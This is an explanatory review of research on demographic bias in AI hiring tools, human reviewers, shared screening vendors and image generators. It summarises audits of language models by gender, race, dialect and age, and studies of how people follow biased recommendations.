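A model can favour a group in one decision and penalise it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 act as hiring managers. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than men with the same CV, yet most of the models offered women less money. The pay gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries.

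Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found that language models estimated lower salaries for women. They used five models and 2,484 CVs, and made male and female versions of every CV for six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases. One CV described the woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The male versions got salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher in every combination of model and recruiter role. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

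Keita and colleagues varied the names and the descriptions separately on 300 CVs, because an employer might have good reason to pay someone described as a technical lead more. A male name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one model when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Male-style descriptions raised the estimate in every case. The models also wrote short recommendations, which used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness for women. Those differences came mostly from the descriptions in the CV and seldom from the name.

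The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score men and women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that run on ordinary computers. The prompt stated a candidate's race or sex, and the models scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to that candidate. Women scored 6.72 and men 6.85 for adverts with words such as "competitive", but women scored 7.53 and men 7.11 for adverts with words such as "collaborative".

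For race, they compared adverts that welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds with adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Wording of the advert | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 | 7.16 |
| Cultural fit | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 | 6.16 |

White candidates had the lowest score under both wordings, so the cultural-fit adverts mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had under the inclusive ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call that advantage an overcorrection, but describe the larger falls in non-white candidates' scores as a penalty. Because the prompts named each candidate's race, the scores may be a poor guide to how a model would judge candidates from a CV alone.

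### Dialect

The clearest evidence of a penalty concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which linguists play people recordings in different dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, and measured which traits the models linked to the speaker. The models linked African American English with traits such as "lazy" and "dirty", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs.

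The same models' output about African Americans was more favourable when a prompt mentioned race explicitly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback. A test of those models that used only explicit questions about Black people would have missed the prejudice.

Later models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested how 19 models from nine organisations respond to names and dialect. To test names, he inserted them into short biographies and asked yes-or-no questions about the person. The share of yes answers on whether the person was hireable was on average 3 percentage points higher for Black names than for white names, and 8 points higher for Arab names. In the dialect test, the share was 31 points lower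 when the same content was written in African American English, and every model showed a penalty.

The favourable results for names did not extend to every question. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive and less self-disciplined, although most of these differences were small. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected name-based bias in hiring decisions because outsiders can easily test for it, but did not correct less visible biases. His results are consistent with that explanation, but he could not test it because he had no access to information about how the companies trained their models.

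Whether all of the dialect gap is unfair depends on what one thinks a model should do. The largest difference was in ratings of professional tone, and many employers expect standard English in an application. That doesn't excuse the lower intelligence scores that 16 of the 19 models gave the dialect texts. The size of the hireability gap is less certain than its direction, because it rests on 15 short introductions in which Törnberg deliberately included dialect features. Real applicants may use fewer of these features, or none, when they write to an employer.

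Comparing people side by side can make the penalty worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models score about 2,000 tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard English. The models gave the African American English tweets lower scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when both versions appeared in one prompt, and also when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues had found that explicit labels reduced the bias, so making a prompt more explicit does not reliably help.

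### When the prompt resembles a real job

Most of these audits used short prompts, but employers usually give the model more information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple screening prompt that included a warning against discrimination. Four openly available models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one of the models, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

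GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases don't seem to explain it.

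Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some CVs and added membership of a university's alumni network. Even without names, the models favoured candidates from historically Black universities over those from mostly white universities of similar standing.

### What accounts for the conflicting results

The most useful comparisons change one thing and keep the rest the same. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same applicants and prompt, and the racial gap ranged from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, so the variation must come from the models. Gerszberg and colleagues kept the models and CVs the same and changed only the question. The models favoured women in hiring but gave them lower pay when setting salaries. An audit of interview decisions therefore cannot show that a model sets salaries fairly.

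The cue used to signal race explains the sharpest disagreement. The 19 models Törnberg tested favoured Black names on hireability but penalised African American English on the same question. The two tests used different texts, but that is unlikely to explain opposite results in all 19 models.

Test design also matters, some parts more than others. The difference between rating and ranking was small in Lukk's study, and Vohra and Ravikiran could not find the reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Adding company details changed the racial gap by up to 9 points, more than the difference between any two models in Gao and colleagues' audit. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result does not show whether newer models would also become biased when an employer describes the company.

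### Instructions and changes inside the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. All four worked with simple prompts, but none was reliable once the prompt included company details. Gerszberg and colleagues found that a statement about diversity and fairness reduced bias in some tests but not in others.

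The model's explanation does not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

They had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every piece of a word into a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat such a list, v, as a point in space and look for a direction along which the points for Black and white candidates tend to differ. Karvonen and Marks found this direction by running each model on invented scenarios with different candidates, averaging the numbers for each group, subtracting one average from the other and rescaling the result. They then made the following change at every layer:

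v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, with a length of 1, v · u is the point's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose b is 3, and two candidates have positions of 4.1 and 1.8. The change moves both to 3 and leaves everything else about them unchanged. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The researchers made a separate change for sex.

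In the openly available models, this usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the bias based on universities, even though the researchers had not used universities to find the direction. The models lost some general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

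An employer can use this method only on a model whose internal numbers it can change, which rules out most commercial chatbots unless the developer does the work. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates, and men and women. They did not test dialect. Kondapally and colleagues addressed dialect with further training, teaching a model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model scored tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side, as an employer choosing between applicants would.

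## What human reviewers and shared vendors add to a biased recommendation

Employers seldom leave a rejection entirely to a program. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. A reviewer may correct a biased recommendation, pass it on or make it worse. After one employer rejects an applicant, the next may also use the same program to screen them.

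### People screening CVs with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues recruited American adults online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and analysed the choices of 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men, two to equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian, and one to someone unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified applicants therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

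Participants received no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that treated the groups equally, leaned towards one group or recommended only that group. The researchers based the size of the lean on how three real language models ranked similar CVs.

| Recommendations | Chance of picking more white applicants, high-status jobs | Chance of picking more white applicants, low-status jobs |
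|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning white | 75% | 70% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Leaning non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference. When the program's advice favoured one group, they favoured that group about as often as the program did. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices. Those who considered the advice unimportant mostly resisted it when it matched a familiar stereotype, such as by favouring white applicants for well-paid jobs, but not when it contradicted one.

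Before screening the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs by about 13%. The evidence for using it as training is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seemed to shift choices in general rather than make people more resistant to biased advice.

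The 90% figure probably overstates how readily recruiters would follow a bad recommendation. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants had no strong reason to overrule the program. The program never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment does not show whether people would pick a worse candidate on its advice. Participants also had little time and nothing at stake. But employers often choose between similar applicants in a hurry, and a biased recommendation could then easily decide who gets the interview.

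### Why a fair reviewer can leave the bias in place

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to a program's output and miss errors that one has the information to detect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring a program were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A better program may not help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes research in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality program but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

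Even an attentive, unbiased reviewer may fail to correct a biased recommendation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same range of qualifications apply for a job, and a program forwards 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A reviewer who approves half of each group leaves 15 men and 10 women, the same ratio as before. To end with 12 of each, the reviewer would have to approve 40% of the men and 60% of the women. The reviewer could not see the need for this from any single CV, because the gap is visible only in the totals.

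The reviewer also cannot approve someone the program never forwarded. The best candidates for correcting the gap are among the 80 women it left out, and a recruiter would have to search outside the list to find them.

### Recruiters and admissions officers at work

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters who could make that search. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, shows its recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. They can use the list, ignore it or search the CV database themselves, and the results hide names, photographs and sex. The study covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

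| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Program alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| – picks from the list | 0.79 |
| – picks from the later search | 0.88 |

The recruiters narrowed the program's gap when they chose from its list, and narrowed it further when they did their own searches. The figure for the program alone is hypothetical because Jobindex did not contact people automatically.

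The small advantage of combining the two is less certain than the program's poor result. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs they used it for may differ from the others. The program's own top recommendations were also slightly more balanced for those jobs (0.71) than for all jobs (0.70). The ratios compare women and men across the whole database rather than among people qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.

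Lee and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers read 19,545 applications. Two models with similar accuracy scored each applicant's predicted chance of admission from 1 to 10, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Officers were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to admit an applicant when they saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

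The university did not use the score as a cut-off, and the officers also considered recommendation letters and the university's own priorities, which the models did not capture. The score was therefore probably easier to disregard than the advice in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. But the data cannot rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be large given that only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed got in. The admissions experiment also tested arbitrary differences between models rather than a consistent bias against one group.

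### When reviewers correct and when they add bias

Reviewers can correct a program when they have information it lacks and the authority to act on it. Lee and colleagues summarise a study of child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score alongside their own judgement. The gap between the shares of Black and white children they referred for investigation was 9%, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone. In related research, screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

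Human discretion can also widen a gap. After Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, with or without an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Adding the estimate lowered the chance of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. A test of the risk estimates alone would not detect this difference, because it arose from how judges used them.

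How often people follow a program's advice is also weak evidence of whether they improve on it. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, while judges in a field trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. A low rate is good if the program is biased, unless the reviewer is more biased.

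### People, programs and the two together

The strongest case that an algorithm could reduce disparities comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City records to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, detaining people by predicted risk cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

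The main objection is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that the records do not show. A simulation that assumes they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released could therefore make the algorithm look better than it is.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues partly answered this by using differences between judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The model can start with the lenient judges' 90 and detain the ten with the highest predicted risk. The lenient judges released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare them with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. The model did better than the stricter judges on this kind of test. But the test cannot show what would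 happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges detain.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a later study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Removing all judges' discretion would therefore lose some valuable corrections, but letting every judge keep it would preserve many more bad overrides.

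A child protection trial gives a more favourable picture of people working with algorithms. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers in an American county could see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate, in a trial covering 4,681 children. As in the Latin American system described earlier, the model predicted removal from the family, but here the workers treated the score as a prompt rather than an instruction. Seeing the score did not lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that it led them to discuss family structure and recent changes more often.

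Hospital admissions involving injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children much more often than others, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of that improvement is very uncertain. Gaps in health outcomes between groups also appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount.

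Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, because the law required workers to investigate some reports regardless of the score, so they simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did, without clear evidence that it would have protected children better. In this setting, workers and the algorithm together look fairer than either alone. That result depends on workers who discussed cases in teams and had relevant information that the model lacked. It would not carry over to a recruiter who approves a shortlist in a few minutes.

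### Ten screeners or ten copies of one

An applicant whom one reviewer wrongly rejects can normally try another employer. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening program, and each program rejects half of all qualified applicants. If the rejections are independent, the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected by all ten is:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If ten employers each independently reject half of the qualified applicants, about one qualified applicant in 1,000 gets no interview. If the employers instead use ten copies of the same program, with the same settings and the same information, all ten reject the same half. Qualified applicants still get an average of five interviews, but half of them get ten and the other half get none.

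Sharing a program also changes the effect of its bias. Suppose each program rejects 40% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. Ten independent programs would all reject about one qualified man in 9,500 and one qualified woman in 165. Ten copies of the same program would all reject 40% of the men and 60% of the women. The bias in each decision is the same, but women can no longer make up for it by applying elsewhere.

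When many employers rely on the same system, or on very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. According to a figure cited in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same CV-screening service. These companies did not necessarily all reject the same people, because employers can set different requirements and advertise different jobs. In practice, employers' screening falls somewhere between fully independent programs and identical copies of one program.

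### People whom every system fails

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring where systems fall in that range by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example of ten programs, the expected share is about 0.1%. If 5% of applicants failed every screen, the ratio would be about 51.

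In tests on standard fairness datasets, training systems on the same data reliably concentrated failures more heavily on the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for different tasks, did not always have this effect, which depended on how developers adapted the model.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) then examined commercial systems for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They found inputs that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it mostly improved on inputs that another system already got right. In dermatology, all the models failed together more often on images of patients from some racial groups than others, but human predictions did not show this pattern. These systems mostly classified data rather than allocating jobs or loans, so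 the study shows shared errors but not repeated rejection by employers.

A shared program can also lower the quality of hiring, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a mathematical model. In a simpler invented example, two employers hire one after the other from a pool with one outstanding applicant. A program spots that applicant 70% of the time, and each employer's recruiter does so 60% of the time. If both employers use the program, at least one spots the applicant 70% of the time, because they both miss whenever it does. With separate recruiters, the figure is:

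0.6 + (0.4 × 0.6) = 84%

The loss arises because the second employer no longer provides an independent opinion. It can occur even if the program is unbiased and the economy does not change unexpectedly.

### Different language models, similar decisions

Buying from different vendors may not provide independent assessments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and warned that employers using them could repeatedly screen out the same applicants.

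*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured this with ten openly available models from ten organisations. The models chose between two applicants for vacancies in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

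If each model rejected half of the applicants independently, about 1.1% would be excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% for models with only pretraining and 17.3% after further training. Most of the rise came from greater agreement about skills and experience. Some of the excluded applicants may have been weaker than their rivals, so the 17.3% is not an estimate of how many qualified people could find no work.

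Differences between demographic groups are better evidence of shared bias, because the researchers tested each applicant with every combination of race, sex and age. Further training reduced older applicants' chance of selection by 3.6 percentage points on average, with reductions in eight of the ten models. After this training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the ratio between those rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

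The models were small and were given brief profiles rather than full CVs. The age signal is also imperfect, because changing only the graduation date gives an older applicant the same listed experience as a younger one, which a model could treat as slower progress. Still, an audit of any one model could not have shown how often the others rejected the same people.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk of systematic exclusion. It also notes that a single standard may give applicants too little or too much control over their prospects, leaving some with no way to improve their chances but making it too easy for others to game the system. Bone and colleagues found that ten separately developed models agreed much more than independent screeners would. Replacing one shared vendor with several would therefore achieve less than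 if their models were independent.

Bone and colleagues propose that regulators audit bias across employers, and that companies use more varied training data and sampling methods that make decisions less alike. A small random element could have a large effect. Suppose ten employers use the same program to choose 50 people to interview from the same 100 qualified applicants. If they all interview the program's top 50, the other 50 get no interview. If each instead interviews the top 45 and fills the other five places by a separate lottery among the remaining 55, the expected number with no interview falls to about 21. However, each employer gives up five of the program's preferred candidates, who may be better than those chosen by lottery if the program's ranking is accurate.

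## How generated text and images repeat stereotypes, and what that does to people

If an employer uses an image generator to illustrate a job advert for an engineer and the picture shows a man, the picture repeats a stereotype. Critics say that it also reinforces the stereotype by changing what viewers believe. The evidence that AI systems repeat stereotypes is much stronger than the evidence that they reinforce them.

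### How a lean in the data grows in the output

Stereotyped output usually starts with lopsided training data. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) examined the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". Across the 685 occupations that could be matched with US labour statistics, the average share of men was about 54% in the workforce and 57.5% in the images. A generator that copied online pictures perfectly would therefore show slightly too many men. News text had no overall lean towards either sex for the same occupations, partly because a sentence can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's sex, which a photograph usually can't do.

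Training turns these frequencies into probabilities, as in the earlier example of "his" and "her" after a phrase about a judge. The lean can then grow when the system produces its output. Suppose a language model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. Before picking a word, the program can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

new probability of "he" = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

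At a temperature of 1, the split between "he" and "she" stays at 60/40. At 0.5, the calculation is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), which gives 69% for "he" and 31% for "she". As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, and the split becomes 100/0. People usually lower the temperature to make text more predictable, without thinking about its effect on stereotypes.

Many image generators have a setting called guidance, which has a similar effect. The generator compares what it would draw with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Suppose half of the people it draws without a prompt are men, and the prompt "engineer" would raise that to 60% without guidance. The prompt multiplies the odds of a man by 1.5. In an idealised calculation, a guidance scale of 7.5 raises that factor to the power of 7.5, which is about 21, so 95% of the engineers are men.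 Real generators do not follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how guidance can turn a modest skew into nearly uniform output.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) showed amplification in an earlier kind of system that labels pictures instead of creating them. Suppose 60% of the cooks in the training pictures are women, and the program is then given pictures too blurred to show the cook's sex. If it always chooses the more likely label, it will label every blurred cook a woman. The paper's remedy was to constrain the predictions as a whole so that their totals stayed close to the proportions in the training data. This reduced the amplification but left the bias already in the data.

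### What has changed in image generators since 2023

In 2023 researchers published several audits of the first widely used image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises two of them. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew occupations according to historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues tested 150 occupations on Stable Diffusion and other models and found that white people and men dominated the pictures.

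Gupta and Brown then tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They generated 2,000 pictures with each of four versions, covering ten historically male-dominated occupations and ten historically female-dominated ones. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in the widely used SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. All four versions underrepresented women relative to the American workforce, by 20 to 31 percentage points on average.

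These versions exaggerated stereotypes, and they also drew mostly men in jobs that mostly women do. About 74% of American teachers in the relevant category are women, but only 17% of the teachers drawn by version 2.1 were. Women make up 48% of scientists, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. The exact figures depend on software that classified each face, and one of the two researchers checked only 50 of its labels, but an error rate of a few per cent could not explain gaps this large.

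Commercial generators released later follow the stereotypes more closely. In July and August 2025, Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 of these generators the same 75 prompts, each describing someone at work without mentioning their sex. The table shows the percentage of men in the pictures from six of the models.

| Model | Male-dominated jobs | Jobs linked with neither sex | Female-dominated jobs |
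|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 (Amazon) | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |
| Average of all 13 models | 93% | 68% | 22.5% |
| American workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% |

An overall count of men and women can hide stereotyping. Gen-4 was one of the most stereotyped models, but its total alone would place it among the fairest. Men appeared in 47% of all its pictures, yet it showed men in nearly all the male-dominated jobs and women in nearly all the female-dominated ones.

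On average, the models overrepresented men in every group of jobs. In male-dominated jobs, men appeared about 12 percentage points more often than in the workforce, which supports Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify stereotypes. In female-dominated jobs, the average share of men was also slightly higher than in the workforce, which softens the stereotype, although the difference could be chance. Contreras writes that men's share was lower in these jobs, but his own averages contradict this.

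The results for single models are rough, because each percentage comes from at most 25 pictures. Contreras also works for the company that sells the testing software. Still, Recraft V3 drew men in 96% of the jobs linked with neither sex and Gen-4 in 40%, although the eight companies behind the 13 models could all use similar online pictures. Developers' choices must therefore matter, whether in selecting training data, adjusting the model or rewriting users' prompts.

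The two leading companies' image models can skew toward opposite genders. In January 2026, Balestrio asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for realistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone" (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). Women appeared in 93.7% of Gemini's 1,600 pictures and 29.4% of GPT's 1,600. GPT's results varied greatly with the wording. It drew a man for 99% of the requests for "a human being" but a woman for 72.5% of the requests for "someone".

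Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected an earlier lean towards men, but he had no information about how either company trained its model. His own results on race make this explanation less convincing, because a general effort to make the pictures more diverse would probably have changed race as well as sex. Software classified about 96% of the people in each model's pictures as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black or Asian.

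Image generators can also be biased in how they portray people, which audits that only count men and women do not measure. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a study of more than 15,000 pictures from DALL-E 2. In female-dominated occupations, the model drew women smiling and with their heads tilted down more often than men. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 with prompts that did not mention looks. Human raters scored the faces from all 23 generators in the main comparison as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

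Alvero and colleagues used programs trained on human ratings to score AI-generated faces. For every generator, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on both main measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. Because the scoring programs may themselves favour white faces, the researchers also scored photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures, so most of the gap in the generated pictures came from the generators. However, the programs agreed only moderately with human raters, and they differed over which group ranked highest.

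Evidence about video is more limited. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, often linked men and women with stereotypical jobs and behaviour. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) adapts a test, originally for words, of how closely groups are associated with pleasant or unpleasant things. Both papers cover only Sora, so they do not show how video generators compare or whether they have improved.

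Since 2023, the general lean towards men has weakened or reversed in some products, but nearly all of them still link particular jobs to one sex. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. US figures were available for eight of those 11, and in seven of the eight, women made up a larger share of the occupation than of the whole workforce. This is close to what a generator would produce if it always drew the more likely sex for each job.

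### Stereotypes in text that passes the usual tests

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one of the best-known tests of stereotypes in language models. Each item describes two people from different groups and asks a question about them. In an invented example, a man and a woman took a maths exam, and the question is which of them failed. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Another version adds that the man failed, which makes "the man" the correct answer. The benchmark measures whether a model relies on a stereotype when information is missing, and whether it still does so when the text contradicts the stereotype.

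A model can get every ambiguous question in BBQ right by learning to answer that there isn't enough information. But when someone asks for a story or a sample CV, the model has to invent the missing details, and a good BBQ score is little help in predicting which ones it will choose.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025), Bai and colleagues described a test for associations that such questions miss. They adapted it from the implicit association test, which relies on people's reaction times. A language model's speed would not be informative, so they asked models to assign words to names instead. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), a model might get the names John and Sara and a list including "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". If it gives most of the domestic words to Sara, it has reproduced the stereotype. Most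 of the models that passed explicit tests of bias reproduced stereotypes on this test, including those about race and sex.

The meaning of these associations is less clear. The model has to give "kitchen" to someone, and it may treat the task as a request for the usual association. A person who knows a stereotype but rejects it could produce the same list. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long disagreed about what the human test measures. One view is that it reflects patterns in a person's surroundings more than personal prejudice. That view fits language models well, because older programs trained only on which words occur together show associations similar to those found in people.

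The paper also reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces some of these associations. *Could you be wrong* found a simpler remedy in a follow-up prompt that asked ChatGPT whether it could be wrong. ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word list. Both results suggest that the stereotype is a first response that the model can revise, though most users never ask it to.

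Associations matter more if they affect text that people use. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect tests showed that associations can affect judgements of a speaker. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) provides a case involving CVs. The researchers chose age because, unlike most stereotypes, it can be checked against fact. Working women and men in America have similar ages overall, yet women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In production and service jobs, women workers were older than the men, but Google's images showed them as younger.

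In June 2024 the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model behind ChatGPT, to write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. Within the same occupation, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model also generated the applicants' names, the men were still 1.3 years older.

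The researchers then had the same model score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. The extra benefit for men was about 0.04 points per year, so a 30-year age difference would add only 1.2 points. This effect is small, but it could change who makes a shortlist if many scores are close. Among young applicants, women's CVs scored higher than men's.

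The invented experience is the more direct problem. People usually correct the dates and jobs in a draft of their own CV, but a teacher or trainer who asks for sample CVs has no real facts to check them against, and may hand out a set in which the women are consistently less experienced.

### Whether exposure changes what people think

Researchers must compare people who see stereotyped output with similar people who don't to show that it reinforces stereotypes. Some of the best experiments used internet searches, which expose people to biased pictures much as an image generator does.

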